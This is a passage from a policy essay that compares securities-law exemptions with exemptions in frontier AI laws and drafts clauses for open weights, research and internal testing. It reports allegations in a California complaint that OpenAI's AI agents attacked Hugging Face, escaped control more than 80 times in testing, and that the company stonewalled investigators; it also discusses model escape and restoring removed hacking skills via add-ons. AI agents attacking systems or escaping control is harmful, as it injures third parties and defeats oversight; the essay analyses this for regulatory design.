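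States have had little power over Rule 506 offerings before sale since the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 barred them from requiring registration. They can still collect notices and fees and prosecute fraud. NASAA (2026) told the Senate that where states still review offerings, they can go further than SEC staff, who mainly check whether a company has disclosed its fees and conflicts of interest. A state may also ask whether the fees are excessive or the whole structure is unfair. Ohio's regulator put the cost of state review at generally less than 0.1% of an offering's total expenses. NASAA has an obvious interest in preserving its members' powers, and the cost figure leaves out delay, which companies may mind more than fees.

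Brokers must investigate a private placement before recommending it, so they are supposed to catch some of the problems first. freewritings.law's *FINRA's 2026 Report Flags Issues and Effective Practices Relating to Private Placements* (2026) reports that some firms told FINRA they had made no recommendation, or that the recommendation came from the company selling the shares, despite evidence to the contrary.

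### Misconduct that moves between regulators

A regulator can also remove someone from one market without keeping them out of others. Many American financial advisers sell more than one kind of product, and they work under several regulators. FINRA supervises brokers, the SEC and the states supervise investment advisers, and state insurance departments supervise people who sell insurance.

Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, linked records across these systems and followed people after they left the brokerage industry. A little over a third stayed in at least one other system. Advisers were significantly more likely to switch after serious misconduct, and those who switched with a bad record were significantly more likely to offend again. Those with serious records disproportionately ended up in insurance. Over 16% of the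 former brokers who became insurance agents had a record of misconduct, and almost 12% had a record of serious misconduct, according to *Investors beware*, a summary of the research from Stanford's SIEPR.

The study can't show that weaker supervision attracted these advisers to insurance. An adviser expelled by FINRA needs other work, and insurance is a natural choice for someone with a list of clients. But the clients face the same risk whatever the reason for the move. They may not notice the change either, because an annuity sold by an insurance agent can look much like an investment sold by a broker. *Does Regulation Actually Clean Up Bad Behavior?* (Basilico, 2025) summarises a later study by the same researchers, which found that FINRA's efforts against "bad brokers" often led them to resurface elsewhere.

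Rule 506(d) partly addresses this, because certain orders from state insurance and banking regulators trigger its bar. But the bar still requires a formal order, and an adviser who resigns during an investigation may never receive one.

### How large the exempt market has become

Companies and funds raised $2.7 trillion through exempt offerings in 2019 and $1.2 trillion through registered ones, according to the SEC. Crowdfund Insider reports that new Regulation D filings peaked at 46,558 in 2021 and were about 30% lower in 2024. Regulation D offerings alone raised $2.1 trillion in 2024 and $2.4 trillion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *SEC Publishes Data on Public and Private Offerings*. In 2025, 374 initial public offerings (IPOs, in which a company first sells shares to the public) raised just over $70 billion. The SEC (2026) highlighted a further increase in IPOs in September.

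But most Regulation D money goes to pooled funds, such as hedge funds and venture capital funds, and some of it is counted twice. If a venture fund raises $500 million under Regulation D and invests it in start-ups that also use Regulation D, the total rises by $1 billion. A hedge fund may put its money straight into public shares. The SEC's *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate for Small Business*, for the 2025 fiscal year, leaves out pooled funds:

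| Route | Amount raised |
|---|---|
| Regulation S and Rule 144A | $1 trillion |
| Rule 506(b) | $378 billion |
| Rule 506(c) | $24 billion |
| Regulation A, crowdfunding and Rule 504 | $1.7 billion |
| **All exempt routes listed** | **About $1.4 trillion** |
| Initial public offerings | $47 billion |
| Other registered offerings | $1.4 trillion |
| **All registered offerings** | **About $1.45 trillion** |

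On these figures, exempt offerings by ordinary companies raise roughly as much as registered ones, but not more, even though the registration rule covers every sale by default. The $1 trillion in the first row includes many bonds that large companies sell to institutions, which have little to do with start-ups staying private. The exempt total is probably a little low, because section 4(a)(2) placements need no Form D.

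### Did exemptions cause the decline in listings?

The number of companies listed on American exchanges fell from about 8,000 in 1996 to about 4,100 in 2012, according to the economists Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz. Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2020), in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, argue that the 1996 Act contributed to the decline. The Act exempted Rule 506 offerings from state registration and let private funds accept many more wealthy investors without registering as investment companies.

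Ewens and Farre-Mensa reasoned that late-stage start-ups gained most from the change because they raise large sums from investors in many states. They therefore compared late-stage start-ups with early-stage ones before and after the Act. Private money for late-stage start-ups increased, and these companies could grow to sizes that few private companies had reached before. Ewens and Farre-Mensa think founders gained bargaining power over investors and used it to stay private for longer, and they don't consider this a failure of the IPO market.

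The comparison is more persuasive than the dates alone, since the internet boom began at about the same time and affected all start-ups. But the boom may have affected late-stage companies differently, which would make the Act's effect hard to isolate. Ewens and Farre-Mensa treat the Act as one of several causes. Many listed companies also disappeared because other companies bought them, which easier private fundraising explains less well.

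Supporters of exemptions see these results as a success. The SEC staff report puts a typical seed round, a start-up's first substantial fundraising, at $1 million to $5 million, and registration would use up too much of that. Founders who keep their companies private avoid quarterly pressure from shareholders, and their investors are mostly professionals who chose the risk. Atkins wants to let more individuals share in the gains while "protecting those investors from bad actors and fraud", as he said when the SEC announced its September proposals.

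Critics think the exemptions have become so broad that they defeat the general rule. In her 2021 speech *Going Dark*, Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, warned that companies large enough to affect whole communities could now avoid public disclosure indefinitely. The law professor Elisabeth de Fontenay argued in *The Deregulation of Private Capital and the Decline of the Public Company* (2017) that private investors use public companies' accounts to value similar private ones, so private markets benefit from disclosure they don't pay for. If too many companies leave the public markets, everyone will have less information.

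The case for exemptions is strongest for small rounds, which make up most of the offerings but not most of the money. A company worth $50 billion can afford audited accounts and a prospectus, so neither the cost of registration nor the needs of start-ups justifies exempting it. Its investors may be able to fend for themselves, but its employees often hold shares too, and its suppliers and customers also depend on it. Schemes like Spaventa's target retail investors who hope to buy into such companies before they list. Because Rule 506 has no upper limit on the amount raised, it does not distinguish that company from a start-up looking for its first $1 million.

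## Enforcing the limits of AI exemptions

Securities law makes a seller prove its exemption, calls for a short notice of the sale, and entitles buyers to a refund if the exemption fails. AI laws have fines, some audits and a register of the largest developers, but they require almost nothing from anyone who relies on an exemption.

| Tool in securities law | Closest thing in AI law |
|---|---|
| Seller has to prove the exemption | EU only, when a provider denies that a very large model poses systemic risk |
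| Notice of an exempt sale (Form D) | A declaration by developers that follow a federal standard instead of a state one |
| Forgiveness of small mistakes (Rule 508) | A good-faith defence, for false statements only |
| Ban on people with a record | None |
| Refunds for buyers | None |
| Fraud claims by buyers | Bans on false statements, which only a public official can enforce |
| Penalties sought by a regulator | Fines in all the laws |

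### Nobody has to claim an exemption

New York and Illinois both require a large frontier developer to keep a disclosure statement on file and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Each state will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

The list will show which developers have the heaviest duties, but not which are avoiding them. A New York university doesn't have to tell the state that it is training a frontier model. A developer that gives a model to a partner for "evaluation" doesn't have to record the purpose, and a company that stops training at 9 × 10^25 operations doesn't have to report its count. In the EU, the provider of an open model can use the documentation exemption without telling anyone. SEC economists could estimate how many Form D filings were missing by checking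 other records, but an AI regulator couldn't make such an estimate because there are no filings to compare.

Legislators have already drafted notice rules. All three states let developers meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one. In New York and Illinois, a developer must first declare that it intends to do so, and breaking the federal standard then also violates state law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar rule for confidential releases. A developer that supplies a model in secret for security reasons may delay its public report only if it sends the report to the Commerce Department by the time of the release.

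The EU AI Act comes closest to a rule on proof. A provider whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks. A provider that believes its model poses no systemic risk despite its size must submit its arguments, and the Commission can reject them. No similar rule covers the Act's exemptions for research and testing.

New York could fix part of this without a new statute. Its law allows the office in charge to add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, so the office could probably make large developers report which outsiders are evaluating their models and why. It couldn't do the same for university research, because the law, including its rulemaking power, doesn't apply to that research.

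### What a violation costs

The maximum penalties differ enormously:

| | First violation | Later violations | Missing disclosure statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $1 million | No statement required |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million | $3 million | $1,000 a day |
| FRONTIER Act bill | $1 million a day | $1 million a day | $10,000 a day |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same | No statement required |

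Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the 2026 rewrite cut New York's penalties to a tenth of the original $10 million and $30 million. In New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only large developers have to pay them.

A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about four and a half hours. Ignoring the disclosure statement for a year could cost it $365,000. The EU could fine the same company $60 million.

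Misusing an exemption isn't a separate violation under the state laws. If a developer calls a commercial pilot an evaluation, its violation is failing to publish a transparency report. In New York and Illinois, the fine depends on the severity of the violation, but it can't exceed $1 million for a first violation, however many customers the pilot had. By contrast, a company that sells shares to one buyer too many under Rule 506(b) may have to refund every buyer.

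There are some good reasons to keep fines low. These laws mostly require documents, and a developer that misreads a vague definition shouldn't face ruin. Large AI companies also sell to governments and banks, which may care more about a public finding of dishonesty than the developer cares about a $1 million fine. But low fines give the least protection against a company that has decided the exemption is worth abusing.

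Fines may also be the EU's strongest tool. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's new powers as of August 2, 2026, which include evaluating models and restricting access to them. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the Commission's AI Office can't restrict a model from the market and that fines are its strongest power. The Act's wording partly supports both descriptions. Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. Scannell added that restricting a model might not matter if people could still find it online.

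### False statements

New York and Illinois prohibit all frontier developers, including smaller ones, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither rule applies to good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

That defence has two parts, so an honest but careless developer can still be liable. This is stricter than Rule 10b-5, which requires knowledge or recklessness. The FRONTIER Act bill would be more lenient because it would cover only statements that a developer knows to be inaccurate, and only in transparency reports.

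The state frontier AI laws ban false statements about catastrophic risk, but they probably don't cover false statements about whether the law applies to a developer. For example, a developer might falsely say that it used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, or that a partner received a model only to evaluate it. General laws against deceptive business practices might cover such claims. A legislature could close the gap by adding "or about whether this law applies to it" to the ban, and by applying the penalty to developers of every size.

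### Who would notice

Illinois will have the first compulsory audits. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to start looking for auditors before 2028.

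An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework, but the audit also covers the duty to publish transparency reports. To check that duty properly, the auditor would have to ask which outsiders received each model and why. The audit could therefore expose a fake evaluation, although the law doesn't mention exemptions. It won't catch companies that wrongly claim to be too small to be covered, because they won't hire an auditor. The state also sees only a redacted report, whereas the proposed FRONTIER Act would let federal officials read the full assessments of very large developers.

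Employees may be better placed than auditors to see an exemption being abused. Illinois bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation or a serious danger, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales manager who knows that an "evaluation partner" is a paying customer would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. California also protects whistleblowers, but New York's law does not. None of the three states offers rewards for tips like the SEC's.

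The EU's AI Office has started by asking companies for information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reports that more than 30 companies received them, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright among the topics. Asking a whole industry at once has an advantage over audits because the regulator can compare the answers and notice when one company's account of its testing looks odd.

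A regulator still has to get answers from the companies it investigates. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

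No court has tested these allegations yet. If the figure is right, the state learned of most of those events only because it investigated. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, days later. A duty to report incidents is of limited use if the developer doesn't monitor its systems closely enough to notice them. The FRONTIER Act bill would at least require developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours, while the state laws cover loss of control only if someone is hurt.

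### Why a refund won't work

Refunds work for securities because a sale has two parties, and undoing it puts both roughly where they started.

Published weights cannot be handed back. A developer could ask everyone who downloaded the model to delete it, but the people most likely to misuse it would be the least likely to comply. The threat of having to issue refunds would not deter the developer either, because most of those who downloaded the model paid nothing.

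The other problem is that the injured person may have had no dealings with the developer. Suppose someone uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital loses $3 million. The hospital has nothing to return because it never bought anything, and the attacker may have no complaint about the model.

A closed model is more like a security. If a developer sold access under a false "evaluation" label, a regulator could make it refund its customers and close their accounts. That would take away the profit, which is a large part of what rescission does. But the code the model wrote for those customers would still exist, and so would any smaller model they had trained on its answers.

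### Substitutes

| Substitute | Helps before weights spread? | Helps an injured stranger? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Only as a deterrent | Yes, if the developer can pay | Hard to prove the cause |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, if the insurer checks first | Yes, up to the limit | Nobody knows how to price it |
| Notice before the act | Yes | No | Useless if nobody reads it |
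| Suspending the exemption | Only for later models | No | Little threat to a company with one model |

Courts can already hold AI companies liable under general law. The New York and Illinois laws don't give injured people a new right to sue, but they leave existing rights in place. California's case against OpenAI appears to rely on general law, since its caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes instead of SB 53. In a nuisance claim, the plaintiff asks a court to end, or "abate", a continuing danger to the public. In the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Claims under these general laws don't depend on whether the company was testing or deploying, so an exemption from a frontier AI law doesn't protect against them.

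The weakness of liability is that a developer can lose only what it has. Suppose a company with $50 million publishes a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the company's expected loss is only $500,000, because it would go bankrupt first. Victims would also have to show that this model, rather than another model or a search engine, made the damage possible. New York's law expressly leaves large developers free to argue that someone else was responsible.

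Insurance could make up some of the shortfall. If the same company had to carry $500 million of cover, an insurer that knew the odds would charge more than $5 million, which is ten times the company's own expected loss. The company would then have a reason to make the model safer or not to publish it. American nuclear plants have had to carry insurance under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and their operators now share the cost of any accident too large for one plant's policy. But there are fewer than a hundred American reactors, and engineers have studied their failures for decades. An insurer asked to cover an open-weight model would have to guess at the 1% probability, and might refuse.

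Prior notice is the least burdensome of the four and the only one suited to an irreversible step. It won't stop anything by itself, but it lets an official ask questions while the weights are still on the developer's machines.

Suspension works best against companies that expect to need the exemption again. The proposed FRONTIER Act contains a much stronger version of suspension. It would let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would last up to 45 days and later ones up to 90 days each, with penalties of up to $10 million a day. An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, which would address distillation better than any state law does.

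Even that order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly acting with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as transparency, auditing and incident reports, so the country would depend much more on one federal official's willingness to act.

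I expect the best combination to vary with the exemption, so the clauses below rely on notice and testing before publication for open weights, containment for research, and a time limit for internal use.

### A clause for open weights

The author drafted the next three clauses, and no legislature has considered them. In each, a "covered model" is one trained with more than 10^25 operations, or with more than 10^24 if it was distilled from a frontier model. At the chip prices used earlier, those amounts of computing cost about $14 million and $1.4 million. "Full duties" means everything the law would otherwise require before release.

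> A developer may publish the weights of a covered model without meeting the full duties if it has fine-tuned the model for misuse, tested it, and found that it adds little to the dangerous help available from public models. An independent tester must confirm the result. The developer must send both reports to the agency 30 days before publication. Within that time the agency may reject the exemption in writing, with reasons, and the developer may appeal a rejection to a court. Anything that the developer, or someone acting with it, plans to publish for use with the model counts as part of the model. A person who independently modifies a published model need not file. A developer that breaks this clause must pay up to 3% of its annual revenue or 10% of the model's training cost, whichever is higher, and may not use the exemption for two years. This clause expires on January 1, 2029, unless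 the legislature renews it.

A company might remove its model's hacking skills, pass the test and publish the model, only for a friendly firm to release a small add-on file a week later that restores those skills. Under the third paragraph, the company should have tested the model and the add-on together, and emails between the firms would show that they had planned this. If the second firm really acted alone, the clause wouldn't apply to either firm. That seems right for the first company, which did nothing wrong, but it doesn't help the victims.

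A three-person charity that fine-tunes a public model to translate Welsh would have nothing to file, and neither would most academic groups, whose models are far too small to count. The real cost of this clause is that a start-up that spends $14 million on a training run would have to pay for a serious test.

The penalty formula includes training cost because a research company with $3 billion from investors may have no revenue, in which case a fine of 3% of revenue would be zero.

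### A clause for research

> A non-profit university or institute may train and study a covered model without the full duties if it keeps the weights on restricted machines, gives access only to named people and logs what they do. It may publish the weights only under the clause for open weights. Before training, it must send the agency one page giving the model's name, the person in charge, the funders and the planned computing. It must report any theft or escape within 72 hours of learning of it. An institution does not qualify if a company controls it or receives its results before others do. Anyone who obtains the model, whether by purchase, licence or gift, and puts it to commercial use takes on the developer's duties. If an institution breaks this clause, the agency may suspend its exemption for up to two years, but not because of an incident that the institution reported on time, unless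 the institution was reckless. This clause expires on January 1, 2029, unless the legislature renews it.

The obvious way for a company to evade the limits is to fund an institute, let it train the model free of most duties, and take an exclusive licence when the work is done. The company would then become responsible for the model on the day it started selling access. If the company had arranged to see the results early, the institute would never have been exempt. This condition against early access comes from EU copyright law's definition of a research organisation.

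The clause doesn't prevent a subtler company from sending its engineers to the institute as visiting researchers and having them bring back what they learn. Trying to regulate what people remember would harm research far more than the loophole does.

A non-profit with 12 staff and $14 million of donated cloud computing would fill in one page and restrict access to its cloud account, which already keeps logs. Its researchers could start training the same afternoon, because the clause requires notice but not permission.

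### A clause for testing and internal use

> A developer does not owe the full duties for an unreleased covered model while it only trains or tests the model in an environment it controls. It must confidentially notify the agency within seven days of the first test. The exemption ends when anyone uses the model's output in a product, in ordinary business or to build another model. After 60 days of testing, the agency may presume such use unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer must then send the agency a confidential risk assessment within 14 days, and owes the remaining duties at release. All versions built on the same base model count as one model, and affiliates count as the developer. If the model escapes, the exemption ends at once, and the developer must report the escape within 72 hours of when it learned, or should have learned, of it. A developer that fails to file an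 assessment or report is liable for up to $1 million a day. This clause expires on January 1, 2029, unless the legislature renews it.

A developer might give its model a new version number every 59 days and claim that each version had just begun testing, but the third paragraph prevents this. The developer might also describe six months of programming with the model as an evaluation, but its own records would show that its products contained code the model wrote.

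The words "should have learned" are there because of cases like the Hugging Face attack. Without them, a developer could avoid the duty to report by not monitoring its agents.

A start-up acting in good faith, with 15 employees, might need 80 days for its safety tests because its only biology specialist falls ill. On day 60 it would send the agency its test plan and the results so far, and keep the exemption. I don't expect this to take more than a day or two. A harder case is a developer whose experiments with one model suggest a better way to train the next. The clause, if read strictly, would end the exemption at that point, and a regulator would need some guidance to distinguish using a model's output from learning something by testing it.

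### Paperwork and chilled research

Filing a notice would be a small expense at this scale. If it took 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $200 an hour, it would cost $4,000, or about 0.3% of a $1.4 million training run. That weakens the objection that small companies already struggle with forms, though critics can also object that officials rarely read them. The misuse test would cost much more, which is a good reason to keep the thresholds high and to accept one standard test instead of a different one in each state.

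The second complaint is harder to answer, because a filing requirement burdens honest people for no benefit if nobody reads the notices. New York's method of charging large developers for the cost of running its law could pay for staff to read them, and there would be few notices in the first years. The agency should also be lenient about small mistakes. It could treat a harmless late notice much as Rule 508 treats an insignificant error, and keep the penalties for people who file nothing or lie.

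Researchers worry that they will avoid risky but useful topics if an accident could cost them their exemption. The research clause therefore protects an institute that reports an accident on time. Similarly, pilots in the United States who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and the authorities learn about near misses they would otherwise miss. The expiry dates could also unsettle people planning long projects, but the SEC's reviews of the accredited investor limits suggest that without a deadline, nobody will revise the clauses.

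### Free speech

In the United States, any rule on publishing weights will also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour restricting dangerous models and ask which restrictions would survive in court. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which researchers write, read and discuss, but probably not weights, which are instructions to a machine rather than a way for people to exchange ideas. No Supreme Court decision settles either point, and Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that the protection is strong.

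If courts treat weights as speech, a rule requiring official approval before release would be a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it happens. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that a licensing scheme would then need: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal.

The last of these is at odds with the lesson from securities law, where the person claiming an exemption has to prove it. The open-weights clause tries to satisfy both by requiring the developer to produce the test reports and the agency to give reasons within 30 days if it rejects them. Rejection puts the developer back under the duties that apply to everyone else, without itself banning publication. That should be easier to defend than a licence, but the argument would be much weaker if those duties included a flat ban on releasing dangerous models.

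Mandatory reporting can also raise a free speech problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A notice that gives a date, an amount of computing and a test score is more factual and less political, so it should be safer from such a challenge, especially if it is filed confidentially with an agency.

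The research clause does not restrict papers, code or methods, for the same reason. According to Mark and Scher, classifying AI research would require the government to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. They describe the one case in which a court stopped a magazine from publishing secret nuclear research, a 1979 article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.
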